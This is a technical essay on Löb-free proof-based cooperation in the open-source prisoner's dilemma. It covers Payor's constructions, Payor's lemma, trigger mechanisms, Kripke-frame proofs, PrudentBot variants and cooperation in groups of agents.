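FairBot relies only on proofs about its partner, so the partner's reasons for cooperating must be ones it can use in a proof. A program that simulates its partner gets the partner's action directly. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, asks whether the two kinds of program can cooperate with each other. His simulating program, the *ε-grounded FairBot*, cooperates outright with a small probability ε, which keeps chains of simulation from going on forever. Otherwise it simulates how its partner would play against it and copies that action.

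Let Bob be the simulator, and let B now mean that he cooperates whatever his random draw. Let Alice be an ordinary FairBot. Then:

1. PA ⊢ □B → A, by Alice's rule.
2. PA ⊢ A → B. If Alice cooperates, Bob either cooperates at random or copies her.
3. PA ⊢ □B → B, from lines 1 and 2.
4. PA ⊢ B, by Löb's theorem.

Alice finds the proof and cooperates, and so does Bob. To reason about chance in PA, Oesterheld gives Bob's program a string of random bits as an extra input. The proof handles the draws that trigger random cooperation separately from the rest.

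If Alice instead cooperates on a proof of A→B, the argument is even shorter. Line 2 is A→B, which she can prove directly from Bob's code, so she cooperates without needing Löb's theorem. It doesn't matter whether she might have cooperated for some other reason, because Bob copies her action whatever caused it. Payor's objection to A→B doesn't apply here, because it concerns partners that respond to □A, and the simulator responds to A.

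The simulator can cooperate even with CUPOD, provided CUPOD's search has a limit, so that simulating it ends. Suppose CUPOD looks for a proof that Bob defects in every random draw. Bob cooperates outright in some draws, so the claim is false and a sound system cannot prove it. CUPOD reaches its limit without finding a proof and cooperates, and Bob copies it. The result changes if CUPOD instead defects when it finds a proof that Bob defects with probability at least 1−ε. CUPOD's defection would make Bob defect with probability exactly 1−ε, so by the bounded form of Löb's theorem CUPOD finds the proof and defects, if its limit is large enough.

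Bob's random cooperation is itself an extra reason, and it has a price. Against DefectBot he gets 0 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, an average of 1−ε. A partner that always defects against him gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, an average of 1+2ε. This is no better than the 2 from mutual cooperation as long as ε is at most 1/2. (Oesterheld's payoffs are slightly different, and his bound is 2/3.)

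The random cooperation may also keep PrudentBot from cooperating, because PrudentBot requires a proof that its partner defects against DefectBot, and the simulator sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. Oesterheld therefore relaxes the test to require only that the partner defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ. If θ is at most 1−ε, PrudentBot and the simulator cooperate. If θ is higher, PrudentBot defects, and the simulator cooperates only when its random draw makes it do so. With θ and ε within these bounds, any two of FairBot, PrudentBot, the simulator and the agent that proves A→B cooperate with each other, and neither player can gain by switching programs. CliqueBot cooperates with none of them.

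## Cooperating on a proof of "if I provably cooperate, you cooperate"

Bob's rule responds to a proof that Alice cooperates and not to her cooperation itself, so A→B starts from the wrong supposition. Alice should suppose that her cooperation is *provable*, and Payor's second construction has her do so:

A ← □(□A→B)

B ← □A

Alice cooperates if PA proves that her provable cooperation implies Bob's.

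The proof that both cooperate is very short:

1. PA ⊢ □A → B. This is Bob's rule.
2. PA ⊢ □(□A→B), by necessitation.
3. PA ⊢ A, by Alice's rule.
4. PA ⊢ □A, by necessitation, and so PA ⊢ B by Bob's rule.

The sentence Alice has to prove is Bob's rule, so she can read it off his code. Once she has it, she cooperates. Bob can follow the same steps to prove that she cooperates, so her supposition that she provably cooperates turns out to be true.

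The first construction took nine lines and needed positive introspection and a two-way rule. This one needs only necessitation and the "if" half of each rule, so Alice's other reasons for cooperating no longer matter. Suppose her full rule is

A ↔ □(□A→B) ∨ R

where R is anything at all, including something Bob can't analyse. Line 3 still holds, and so do the others.

The two-world counterexample to the one-way version of A→B no longer works. □A is false at both worlds, so □A→B is true at both, and the new rule requires Alice to cooperate at both. But she defects at world 2, which breaks the rule.

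### Both agents using the rule

Bob's rule has been simpler than Alice's so far. Suppose he now uses hers, with the names exchanged:

A ← □(□A→B)

B ← □(□B→A)

Alice can no longer read □A→B directly off his code, but she can derive it:

1. PA ⊢ A → (□B→A). If A is true, then any "if" that ends in A is true.
2. PA ⊢ □A → □(□B→A), by necessitation and distribution.
3. PA ⊢ □A → B, by Bob's rule.
4. PA ⊢ □(□A→B), by necessitation.
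5. PA ⊢ A, by Alice's rule.
6. PA ⊢ □A, by necessitation, and so PA ⊢ B by line 3.

Lines 1 to 3 show that this Bob is one of the many Bobs who satisfy B←□A. If he can prove that Alice cooperates, then he can prove that she cooperates *if he provably does*, which is all he needs to cooperate. The proof uses distribution at line 2, but doesn't use positive introspection or Löb's theorem anywhere.

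### Partners that defect

For protection against defectors, Alice again needs the two-way form, A ↔ □(□A→B). In a comment under *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, Payor proves that this agent is unexploitable:

1. PA ⊢ A → □A. Her rule and positive introspection give this, as they did for the first construction.
2. PA ⊢ A → (□□A→□B), from her rule and distribution.
3. PA ⊢ A → □□A, from line 1 and positive introspection.
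4. PA ⊢ A → □B, from lines 2 and 3.

So whenever Alice cooperates, PA proves that Bob does, and if PA is sound, he does. PA can't always take the last step and prove A→B, but anyone who trusts PA can take it for themselves. (Positive introspection is back, though only for Alice's safety. Cooperation didn't use it.)

A commenter pointed out that □A→B is a material implication, so it is true whenever □A is false. If Alice could prove that no proof of her cooperation exists, she could therefore prove □A→B and would cooperate, whatever Bob does. The commenter asked why anyone would build an agent with such a "selfless and self-destructive property".

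Payor replies that Alice never finds a proof of ¬□A. If PA proved ¬□A, it would prove □A→B, so Alice would cooperate by her rule, and PA could prove that too. It would then prove both □A and ¬□A, which is impossible if PA is consistent. Against DefectBot, □A→B is equivalent to ¬□A, so Alice's search fails and she defects.

Payor wasn't fully comfortable with this. He wrote that the construction may work "just because two different weirdnesses are canceling each other out", though he trusted the underlying idea. The match with DefectBot also brought a surprise. It had not been tried before *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* was published, and showing that Alice defects turned out to require assuming PA's consistency, as with FairBot.

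### Payor's lemma

Let Alice play against a copy of herself. The copies act alike, so we can write P for both A and B, and the rule becomes □(□P→P)→P. Payor's lemma is about sentences of this kind:

If PA ⊢ □(□P→P)→P, then PA ⊢ P.

The proof takes six lines:

1. PA ⊢ P → (□P→P), as before.
2. PA ⊢ □P → □(□P→P), by necessitation and distribution.
3. PA ⊢ □(□P→P) → P, by assumption.
4. PA ⊢ □P → P, from lines 2 and 3.
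5. PA ⊢ □(□P→P), by necessitation.
6. PA ⊢ P, from lines 3 and 5.

This is the symmetric two-agent proof with both names replaced by P. Critch first stated the lemma assuming an equivalence between □(□P→P) and P, then noticed that the proof used only one direction and rewrote it. Similarly, Alice doesn't need the "only if" half of her rule.

Line 4 gives □P→P, from which Löb's theorem would immediately give P. The lemma's proof doesn't need Löb's theorem, because the lemma already assumes that P holds if □P→P is provable. Löb's theorem assumes only □P→P, so its proof needs the extra self-referring sentence S. Payor's lemma requires a stronger assumption about P, but a programmer can satisfy it by writing it into the agent's rule. The lemma holds even in K, the weakest of the standard modal logics, as *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* notes.

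Critch reads the lemma as a claim about groups. Let P be "everyone in the group cooperates". He calls a group *trustworthy* if □P→P, that is, if it really will cooperate whenever it verifies that it will. He points out that real groups can fail this condition, since a verifier can have bugs and people can misunderstand themselves. The lemma assumes it is provable that the group cooperates if it verifies its own trustworthiness. If the group verifies that it will cooperate, it has thereby verified that it is trustworthy, so by assumption it cooperates. This means the group cooperates whenever it verifies that it will, so it is trustworthy. Since we have now proved this, the group can verify it, and therefore it cooperates.

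"Trustworthy" has a thin meaning here. A group of DefectBots is trustworthy too if PA is consistent, because it never verifies that it will cooperate. It just can't prove so. (Critch's theorem about groups whose members reason in different systems builds on the lemma.)

*Comparing Payor & Löb* uses a slightly different vocabulary, in which □P is belief, □P→P is reliability, and □(□P→P), belief in one's own reliability, is trust. In these terms, Löb's theorem is that trust implies belief, and Payor's lemma is that if trust provably implies P, then P is believed. A commenter there compares the lemma to an assurance contract, under which each donor pays only if enough others pledge. It is easier to decide to sign such a contract than to donate unconditionally, and the lemma guarantees that the project is funded if everyone signs.

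The lemma also handles a partner that responds to what Alice does rather than to what he can prove about it, like Oesterheld's simulator in the previous section. If Bob is such a partner, PA proves A→B from his code. Alice needs a proof of □A→B, and PA doesn't let her get one by assuming □A→A. But since PA proves A→B, any proof of □A→A can be extended to a proof of □A→B. So □(□A→A) implies □(□A→B), which implies A by Alice's rule. This is the lemma's assumption with A for P, so PA proves A, and therefore B. If Alice looked for a proof of A→B instead, she wouldn't need this argument, because A→B already follows from Bob's code.

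### Two worlds deep

*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, published in March 2026, proves the same cooperation with possible worlds. Recall that □P holds at a world when P holds at every world it sees. Alice and Bob both use the new rule. Suppose that Alice defects in the actual match, which we call world 0, and follow what that requires:

- **World 0.** Alice defects, so she has no proof of □A→B. World 0 must therefore see a world 1 at which □A is true and B is false.
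- **World 1.** Bob defects, so by his rule world 1 must see a world 2 at which □B is true and A is false.
- **World 2.** □A is true at world 1, and world 1 sees world 2, so A is true at world 2. It can't also be false.

So Alice doesn't defect. If Bob is CooperateBot, the contradiction occurs sooner, at world 1, where he would have to defect even though PA proves that he cooperates.

The author reads world 1 as Alice's simulation of Bob, in which she asks what he'll do if she provably cooperates. World 2 is the simulated Bob's simulation of Alice, and her supposition ends the regress there. The author writes, "I imagine you imagining me, and we're done", and says he thinks about Newcomb's problem the same way. In that problem, a predictor called Omega has filled a box with money or left it empty, depending on what it expects you to choose. He pictures Omega and Omega's picture of him, without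 imagining any further levels.

He says that going four worlds deep, as he had to for FairBot, "feels wrong". His July 2026 follow-up, *How to read tableaux*, shows the working in a branching diagram, which he prints largely to show how unpleasant it is. He could reach a contradiction only by manually adding the self-referring sentence from the proof of Löb's theorem. A commenter under Critch's post proves Payor's lemma itself using possible worlds, and also has to look "two possible worlds deep".

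The number four depends on how one sets up the proof, so I would not put much weight on it as a measure of difficulty. A firmer contrast comes from a model with a single world, accessible from itself, where both agents defect. This model is consistent if the agents are FairBots, because □A and □B are both false and neither agent has to cooperate. So without Löb's theorem or something equivalent, no depth is enough to rule out mutual defection between FairBots. The new rule rules out this model immediately, because □A is false, which makes □A→B true at the only world, and Alice then has to cooperate.

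Mutual defection is impossible in this model because an "if" statement is true when its first part is false, the oddity that worried the commenter. Payor had asked himself whether that was a feature or a bug, and guessed that it was part of how the agents rule out a consistent world in which they defect. That seems right, but the proof Alice finds in a match doesn't rely on it, since it derives B from □A using Bob's rule.

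### Betrayal

*Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* (August 2026), by the same author, puts the argument into plain English. Bob *betrays* Alice if he defects even though there is a proof that she cooperates. In symbols this is □A∧¬B, the only case in which □A→B is false. On the new definition, a fair player defects if and only if it is possible that their partner betrays them, meaning that no proof rules it out.

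A fair player never betrays anyone. Suppose Bob is fair and has a proof that Alice cooperates with him. The proof rules out her betraying him by defecting, so he cooperates. Alice knows Bob is fair, so she knows he won't betray her. Since she is also fair, she cooperates.

The author could follow the proof by Löb's theorem that FairBot's definition leads to cooperation, but the proof seemed to him to lack a mechanism. When he imagined himself as one of the players, he never found a way to reason his way out of mutual suspicion. He grants that the two definitions of fairness are equivalent in PA, and that proving this requires Löb's theorem.

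His comparison with human reasoning is based only on his own introspection, as he acknowledges. It does capture one way the proofs resemble ordinary deliberation, since Alice decides by working out what Bob would do.

He also wondered whether Alice, when she simulates Bob in world 1 on the assumption that she provably cooperates, is just simulating him against CooperateBot. She shouldn't care whether Bob would exploit CooperateBot. Payor answered that the simulated Bob still has the full description of Alice, plus a proof that she cooperates *with him*. Bob can't use that proof to learn how she treats anyone else.

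PrudentBot, which defects against CooperateBot, shows that the distinction matters. Let Bob be PrudentBot and let Alice use the two-way rule. Bob tests whether PA+1 proves that Alice defects against DefectBot. It does, regardless of what she assumes about her match with Bob. His only other test is □A. PA can verify all this from the two programs, so it proves □A→B, and Alice and Bob cooperate.

### Which event to suppose

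Payor called this the cleanest two-agent construction he knew and said that it works "for mostly the right reasons". But he thought the condition should be about its own activation rather than about A. Alice wants the condition to activate when *its activation* would be enough to bring about cooperation. □A is broader, because she might provably cooperate due to some other part of her program.

For a Bob who cooperates on any proof of A, the difference is harmless. It can matter if Bob also cares why she cooperates. Suppose he cooperates if he can prove that Alice's search succeeds:

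B ← □□(□A→B)

Suppose Alice also has another reason, R, to cooperate, and consider again a single world that sees only itself. Let R be true there, so Alice cooperates, and let Bob defect. Then □A is true and B is false, so □A→B is false and Alice's search fails. Bob's rule therefore doesn't apply, and both rules hold. Alice provably cooperates because of R, which gives Bob no reason to cooperate, and this causes the failure of the search that would have led him to cooperate. As with A→B, Löb's theorem restores the guarantee of cooperation for agents that reason in PA, but agents without Löb's theorem have no such guarantee.

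In another comment Payor worried that assuming "they will think I cooperate" was too strong and led to unnecessary defection, though he was still working through the details. The possible-worlds proof supposes □A, and its author doesn't think this was a mistake. In this game Bob responds to what he can prove about Alice's action, so the consequences depend on whether her action is provable. He would say the same of a decision with no other player, if we model the agent as someone with a notebook and plenty of time who acts on finding a proof that an action is right. His one hesitation is that an inconsistent PA would prove ¬A as well as A, and Bob's simulation of Alice might find the proof of ¬A first. He therefore suspects that we should suppose that A is provable *and PA is consistent*.

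Payor instead removed A from the supposition by naming the condition X and letting X refer to itself.

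## Putting the decision in a separate mechanism, and cooperation in groups

Payor's third construction takes the search for a proof out of Alice's main program and puts it in a separate mechanism, a trigger called X. She cooperates if PA proves that X activates:

A ← □X

B ← □A

X ↔ □(X→B), or alternatively X ↔ □(□X→B)

As a sentence, X means "the trigger activates". Payor calls the trigger a "loop-cutting gadget" because Alice stops following Bob's reasoning about her there and supposes an answer. The trigger activates if PA proves that its activation (or its provable activation) would make Bob cooperate.

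Here is the proof of cooperation when the trigger looks for X→B:

1. PA ⊢ X → □X. The trigger's rule is two-way, so positive introspection gives this line just as it gave A→□A in the first construction.
2. PA ⊢ □X → □□X, by positive introspection.
3. PA ⊢ □□X → □A, from Alice's rule by necessitation and distribution.
4. PA ⊢ □A → B, which is Bob's rule.
5. PA ⊢ X → B, from lines 1 to 4.
6. PA ⊢ □(X→B), by necessitation, and so PA ⊢ X by the "if" half of the trigger's rule.
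7. PA ⊢ □X, by necessitation, and so PA ⊢ A by Alice's rule. Then PA ⊢ □A, and PA ⊢ B.

If the trigger looks for □X→B instead, lines 2 to 4 are enough. Without line 1, the proof doesn't need the "only if" half of the trigger's rule.

### What Bob has to be able to read

The proof doesn't use the "only if" half of Alice's rule, so her full rule could be A ↔ □X ∨ R, where R is any other reason to cooperate, and Bob wouldn't need to look at R. *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* describes this as Alice revealing a mechanism that can compel her to cooperate, and says the mechanism should be self-contained and easy for Bob to verify.

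Bob also has to verify the connection between the trigger and Alice's action. If some other part of Alice's code could cancel her cooperation after the trigger activates, A←□X would be false and line 3 would fail. So only her reasons to cooperate can be closed to inspection.

Alice is safe when she cooperates because of the trigger. If □X holds and PA is sound, then X is true, so the trigger has found its proof, and what it proved is also true. Bob therefore cooperates in either version. Alice's other reasons for cooperating still need the check described earlier, because R protects her only if it guarantees Bob's cooperation.

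A separate trigger also helps when Bob cares *why* Alice cooperates. In the previous section, Bob cooperated only if he found a proof that her search succeeded, and without Löb's theorem, her other reasons for cooperating could make her search fail. With a trigger, we can write his rule as B←□X. The sentence □X→B is then Bob's rule, so PA proves it, the trigger activates, and both cooperate. R plays no part in the argument, because the supposition is that the trigger activates, not that Alice cooperates.

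For the original Bob, who responds to □A, the separation adds a small requirement, positive introspection. Cooperation through □A→B did not need it before, but here both versions do. Alice responds to a proof about X and Bob responds to a proof about Alice, so he needs to know that X is *provably* provable.

### Which activation to suppose

The objection to A→B was that Bob would have to rule out every illegible reason in Alice's program. X→B has the same weakness on a smaller scale. If the trigger might activate for a reason other than its proof, line 1 fails. The earlier two-world model, with X and A both true only at world 1, then shows that agents without Löb's theorem might not cooperate. X→B is still a reasonable choice, though A→B was not, because a two-way rule is much easier to verify for one small mechanism than for a whole agent.

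Payor now prefers it. The version with □X, which he called brittle and possibly a hack, supposes only that someone has a model in which the trigger fires. In his 2026 comments under *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, he says its attraction is that you can skip showing that your opponent can tell when the trigger has fired. The □X version assumes this step, which is line 1 of the proof, instead of deriving it. In another comment, he says that the conditions for a more prudent agent become simpler to state, which he takes as some evidence for his preference.

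Payor gives no match in which the □X version does worse, and with a two-way trigger in PA there can't be one, because both versions activate exactly when B is provable. If B is provable, so is any conditional that ends in B, and the trigger activates. Conversely, if the trigger activates, then X and □X are both provable, and combining the appropriate one with the conditional the trigger proved gives a proof of B. (*Is there only one FairBot?* reports a similar equivalence between Payor's condition for whole agents and FairBot's.) With a one-way trigger and no Löb's theorem, the □X version is more robust. Payor's preference is therefore about which supposition better represents a choice.

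### A mechanism that makes a choice

He explains in the same comments that an agent contains mechanisms that lead to actions, each with a condition for firing. The ones that look like choices have the form "if I activate, will the outcome satisfy some property? if so I activate".

Let G be the desired outcome. The most direct translation would be X ↔ (X→G), but this can't work as a rule. If X were false, X→G would be true, so X would have to be true. X is therefore true, which makes X→G true, and so G must be true as well. No mechanism can satisfy the rule when G is false. According to Payor, the direct translation fails because it leaves out the model of consequences that the mechanism uses to choose. Adding a proof search as that model gives X ↔ □(X→G), which PA can express for any G.

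On this account, Alice provisionally treats the decision as made and checks whether the outcome is good. Payor thinks the proofs are simpler because they represent choice better, though he presents this as a philosophical view, not a result.

Payor also suggests giving an agent several triggers, one for each ground for action, and trying them in sequence. His attempt to build a new PrudentBot this way shows why the order matters. The agent would first defect if it could prove that defecting leads its partner to cooperate anyway. Failing that, it would cooperate if cooperating leads to mutual cooperation. But a partner has to verify that the first trigger won't fire, and PA can't prove that an unlimited search will fail. The same problem stopped FairBot from cooperating with CUPOD. Payor has sketched a repair in which the agent, once it has found a proof of mutual cooperation, makes only a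 limited search for a way to exploit its partner, so the partner knows how far it has to check. He says he hasn't properly vetted the idea.

The possible-worlds post divides the agent differently, into a "quant" that reports what each action would lead to and a "manager" that acts on the report. A prudent manager cooperates only if the quant reports that the partner will do whatever the agent does. If the quant searches for proofs, this design also depends on the proof system being consistent, because an inconsistent system would prove every possible report and the manager would act on whichever came first.

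### Löb's theorem from a trigger

In a comment below his post, Payor uses a trigger to prove Löb's theorem itself. Suppose PA ⊢ □P→P, and let X be a trigger for P, so that X ↔ □(X→P). Then:

1. PA ⊢ X → (□X→□P), from the trigger's rule and distribution.
2. PA ⊢ X → □X, by positive introspection, as before.
3. PA ⊢ X → □P, from lines 1 and 2.
4. PA ⊢ X → P, from line 3 and the supposition that □P→P.
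5. PA ⊢ □(X→P), by necessitation, and so PA ⊢ X.
6. PA ⊢ P, from lines 4 and 5.

In Payor's description, P is blocked because it requires a proof of P. The trigger activates if activating provably leads to P, and the argument that it does so is the proof P required.

In a note at the top of one version of the post, Payor writes that if the constructions somehow work better than simply using Löb's theorem, he is more confused than before about why.

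The trigger is very close to the usual proof of Löb's theorem, which uses a sentence S such that S ↔ (□S→P). It follows that □S ↔ □(□S→P), so □S is a trigger for P. Conversely, if X is a trigger for P, then the sentence X→P can serve as S.

As in the first construction, Alice's code contains a self-referring sentence that Bob can find. This hardly matters if they both reason in PA, because PA supplies such a sentence for every P, but it could matter for agents whose reasoning doesn't supply one.

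Payor later offered a picture of how the boxes work that makes the role of Löb's theorem easier to see. He imagines the agents holding a discussion over a series of days, in what he calls "discursive time", a term he credits to Sam Eisenstat. □P is true today if P was true on every earlier day. On the first day there are no earlier days, so every □P is true. The trigger therefore activates on the first day and both agents cooperate, and the same rules keep them cooperating on every later day. Löb's theorem corresponds to the assumption that there was a first day. (The other author points out that possible worlds can also branch, although he has not seen this come up in these games.)

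### Three agents, each checking for herself

Now add a third agent, Carol, and let C be the sentence "Carol cooperates". Payor's fourth construction extends the rule based on □A→B in the obvious way:

A ← □(□A→B∧C)

B ← □(□B→A∧C)

C ← □(□C→A∧B)

Each agent cooperates if she finds a proof that the other two will cooperate when she provably does. Payor sketches a proof by induction, in which assuming that one agent provably cooperates turns the others into a smaller group of the same kind. The proof for three agents goes as follows.

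1. PA ⊢ □C → (□(□A→B) → A). If C is provable, a proof of □A→B extends to a proof of □A→B∧C, and Alice's rule applies. In the same way, PA ⊢ □C → (□(□B→A) → B).
2. PA ⊢ □A → □(□B→A), as in the two-agent proof, and so PA ⊢ □C → (□A→B).
3. PA ⊢ □□C → □(□A→B), from line 2 by necessitation and distribution.
4. PA ⊢ □C → □(□A→B), from line 3 and positive introspection, and so PA ⊢ □C → A by line 1.
5. PA ⊢ □C → □A, from line 4 by necessitation, distribution and positive introspection, and so PA ⊢ □C → B by line 2.
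6. PA ⊢ □C → A∧B, and so PA ⊢ □(□C→A∧B).
7. PA ⊢ C, by Carol's rule. Then PA ⊢ □C, and PA ⊢ A∧B by line 6.

The same argument extends the result from any group size to the next. We assume that the newest member provably cooperates, repeat the proof for the smaller group under that assumption, and then use the new member's rule to discharge the assumption.

Two agents didn't need positive introspection, but three do. The assumption □C has to remain available inside the other agents' proofs, and for that we need □□C. A model with three worlds confirms that no cleverer argument gets around this. World 1 sees only world 2, world 2 sees only world 3, and world 3 sees only world 1:

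| | Alice | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| **World 1** | defects | cooperates | cooperates |
| **World 2** | cooperates | defects | cooperates |
| **World 3** | cooperates | cooperates | defects |

At world 1, Alice has no proof that the others cooperate if she provably cooperates, because at world 2 she provably cooperates and Bob still defects. Bob has the same problem at world 2 because of Carol, and Carol has it at world 3 because of Alice. So at least one of them defects at every world, even though every rule holds there.

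### One trigger for the whole group

In Payor's fifth construction, all three respond to the same trigger:

A ← □X

B ← □X

C ← □X

X ↔ □(□X→A∧B∧C)

The three agents' rules together imply □X→A∧B∧C. PA proves this from their programs, and necessitation then supplies the proof that activates the trigger. Applying necessitation again gives □X, so everyone cooperates. This argument needs neither positive introspection nor induction, and it is no harder for a hundred agents than for three.

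However, the agents have agreed on much more in advance. Alice no longer checks what the others will do, so her safety depends on the trigger activating only when it finds its proof. If someone tampers with the trigger so that it always activates, PA proves X, and Alice and Bob cooperate. If Carol ignores the trigger, she can then defect against both. Had Alice and Bob each used a two-way version of their own rule from the fourth construction, Carol's defection would have made both their proof searches fail.

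Payor calls the shared trigger the cleanest way he knows to handle groups, but doesn't clearly prefer it. He warns that centralizing the choice invites manipulation and causes other problems when the verification is unreliable.

### Checking that the group is trustworthy

The group theorem in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, Critch's post of February 2023, has no shared trigger. It also allows the members to reason in different proof systems, as long as each extends PA. Let E be A∧B∧C, "everyone cooperates". Write □ₐ for provability in Alice's system, and □ₑ for provability in all three systems at once. Alice's rule is

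A ← □ₐ(□ₑE→E)

and Bob and Carol have the same rule with their own systems. Each cooperates on a proof that the group is trustworthy, in the sense that *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* gives the word: if the group verifies that it will cooperate, it will.

Together, the three rules imply that if all three systems prove □ₑE→E, then E. In symbols this is □ₑ(□ₑE→E)→E, the assumption of Payor's lemma, so E follows. The lemma requires only that □ₑ satisfy necessitation and distribution. It satisfies necessitation because all three systems prove anything PA proves, and distribution because if all three prove P→Q and P, then all three prove Q.

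The proof for the shared trigger is even shorter than the six or so lines Critch counts for his theorem, so a short proof may partly reflect how much the agents settled beforehand. Critch's agents have to agree on who is in the group and what counts as cooperating. *Comparing Payor & Löb* notes that this makes the strategy a fixed one for a known game, and its author isn't sure how to turn it into a general way of making decisions. A commenter there argues that no designer could write a coalition's aims into its members in advance, because the members have to negotiate those aims while deciding whether to form it.

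Critch also calls the cooperation "unexploitable", but mixing proof systems can undermine this. For example, Alice may have a two-way rule and reason in PA+1, while Bob reasons in PA and Carol is DefectBot. PA proves that Carol defects, so it proves that E is false. PA+1 proves that PA is consistent, and therefore that Bob's system doesn't prove E. Alice concludes that □ₑE is false, which makes □ₑE→E true, so she cooperates with a defector.

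This worried the commenter who called such agents self-destructive. Payor answered that an agent can't prove that no proof of cooperation exists, but that holds only when she reasons about a system at least as strong as her own. If Alice searches in PA, she is safe whatever systems the others use. PA proves □E→□ₑE, so a proof of □ₑE→E gives a proof of □E→E, and by Löb's theorem PA then proves E. Alice therefore relies on Löb's theorem to avoid exploitation, even though the group didn't need it to cooperate. The fourth construction's two-way rule doesn't need Löb's theorem for either purpose, since positive introspection alone gives A→□(B∧C).

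The table compares the three methods:

| | Alice cooperates on a proof that | Does cooperation need positive introspection? | Her safety depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate checks** | if she provably cooperates, Bob and Carol do | with three or more agents | her own search |
| **Shared trigger** | the trigger activates | no | the trigger's search |
| **Group check** | if everyone provably cooperates, everyone does | no | her own search, in a system no stronger than the others' |

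### Groups of people

Payor ends his post with advice for human groups, a sketch of what might work in practice, without evidence from actual groups. It combines the shared trigger with separate checks. The group would entrust the final choice to one or a few leaders whom most members can understand and trust. Members would also build trust with each other, so that each can draw on the others' judgment. If you think your friend Bob usually verifies things well, his opinion of the group is evidence for you too.

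Members' own checks help protect the group against bad leaders. Anyone who finds that something important can't be verified, for example because not everyone can see that the leaders are trustworthy, should tell the whole group. So should anyone who notices that other members can't complete the verification, perhaps because those members can't understand something important. A group that keeps failing to establish that it is trustworthy should recognize this, and may have to dissolve and reorganize into groups that can trust themselves.

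The theorems show that a group cooperates if its members can prove the right things about each other, but people can't prove such things about their colleagues. Payor's alarms are for the cases the proofs exclude, in which verification is partial or mistaken. His last piece of advice is to remember that "yes requires the possibility of no". This corresponds to the "only if" half of a trigger's rule, since members learn something about each other from its activation only if it would have stayed off had the check failed.

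## Whether a proved "if" shows that the partner's choice depends on yours

Every "if" in Payor's constructions is a material implication, so it can be true just because its first part is false or its second part is true, even if Alice's action and Bob's are unconnected. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* says, when it introduces □A→B, that the arrow "doesn't denote real dependence". So Alice might prove her "if" for a reason unrelated to how Bob responds to her. We can test this with DefectBot and CooperateBot, since neither responds to her at all.

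### Partners that ignore Alice

If Bob is DefectBot, PA proves ¬B, and an "if" that ends in B can only be true if its first part is false. The two-way rules A↔□(A→B) and A↔□(□A→B) therefore become

A ↔ □¬A

A ↔ □¬□A

Under the first, Alice cooperates if and only if she proves that she doesn't. Under the second, she cooperates if and only if she proves that there is no proof that she does. Neither sounds like a sensible policy, but both make her defect:

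1. PA ⊢ □⊥ → A, because a contradiction proves whatever she is looking for.
2. PA ⊢ A → □A, by positive introspection, as with the earlier two-way rules.
3. Under the first rule, A implies both □A and □¬A, so PA ⊢ A → □⊥.
4. Under the second rule, A implies □¬□A. It also implies □□A, by line 2 and positive introspection. So again PA ⊢ A → □⊥.

Either way, A is equivalent to □⊥. If PA is consistent, Alice defects and gets 1, although PA can't prove that she defects. FairBot behaves the same way.

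A commenter found □A→B self-destructive, and Payor replied that a consistent PA never refutes □A. The same is true of A. Against DefectBot, A→B is true because the agent defects, which makes A false. But she acts on proofs, and PA can't prove that A is false.

Against CooperateBot, however, PA proves B, so it also proves A→B and □A→B, and Alice cooperates. She gets 2, but could have got 3 by defecting. Payor's reply doesn't help, because the second part of the "if" makes it true here.

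The possible-worlds post counts this as fair play. Barasz and colleagues count it as a mistake, and their cold-virus example shows why dependence matters to them. They say they might well negotiate with a virus that could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly. But an ordinary virus behaves the same way whatever its host does, so the host gains nothing by rewarding it.

### Comparing two matches

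PrudentBot avoids the mistake by looking at a second match. Let D be the sentence "Bob cooperates with DefectBot". If Alice is PrudentBot, her rule is

A ↔ □B ∧ □(¬□⊥→¬D)

The second condition is equivalent to PA+1 proving ¬D, since a proof in PA+1 is a proof in PA that may assume ¬□⊥. It doesn't require Alice to suppose anything about her own action.

CooperateBot fails the second test. FairBot passes because PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot, although PA doesn't. The remaining conditions are A↔□B and B↔□A, the same as for two FairBots, so both players cooperate. Barasz and colleagues note that the second test could use a much stronger system than PA+1. This would let more partners pass without making Alice less safe, since her safety comes from the first test.

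Barasz and colleagues prove that an agent of this kind needs some third program, though a commenter on the possible-worlds post complained that the choice of DefectBot "seems a little hacked", and others there agreed. Suppose an agent follows a rule that uses only what PA proves about the match between the agent and its partner, and that it reaches mutual cooperation with FairBot. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves A, so PA must prove A. PA then also proves □A, which is FairBot's condition, and so proves B. PA proves B against CooperateBot as well. The rule therefore uses the same information about the partner in both matches, so the agent cooperates with CooperateBot too.

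They also prove that letting the rule mention the agent's own action makes no difference, as long as every mention is inside a □. The result therefore covers A→B, □A→B and any other "if" about the two players, however elaborate. No such condition can make an agent both cooperate with FairBot and exploit CooperateBot.

PrudentBot's second match is still only indirect evidence that the partner's choice depends on PrudentBot's. Suppose Bob defects if his partner's code is exactly DefectBot's and cooperates with everyone else. He passes both tests, so PrudentBot cooperates and gets 2. A program that always defected, but whose code differed from DefectBot's, would get 3 from him.

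Other partners reward the opposite behaviour. Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with agents that provably cooperate with DefectBot. They don't expect such programs to arise naturally, but the example shows that no agent does best against every partner.

### Asking what follows from defection

In the comments on his post, the author of *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* proposed a PrudentBot that doesn't mention DefectBot:

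A ↔ □(□A→B) ∧ □(□¬A→¬B)

Alice considers what Bob does if she provably cooperates and what he does if she provably defects. She cooperates only if he would match her in both cases. This seems to be the right way to test whether his choice depends on hers. Payor liked the idea, but expected it to run into the usual difficulties with Löb's theorem if translated directly into proof searches.

Against FairBot, those difficulties are easy to find:

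1. The first condition holds, because □A→B is Bob's rule.
2. Since B is equivalent to □A, the second condition is □(□¬A→¬□A).
3. PA proves both A and ¬A exactly when it is inconsistent, so the second condition is equivalent to □¬□⊥.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, □¬□⊥ is equivalent to □⊥. So A ↔ □⊥.

Alice defects if PA is consistent. FairBot can't prove that she cooperates, so it defects too, and each gets 1.

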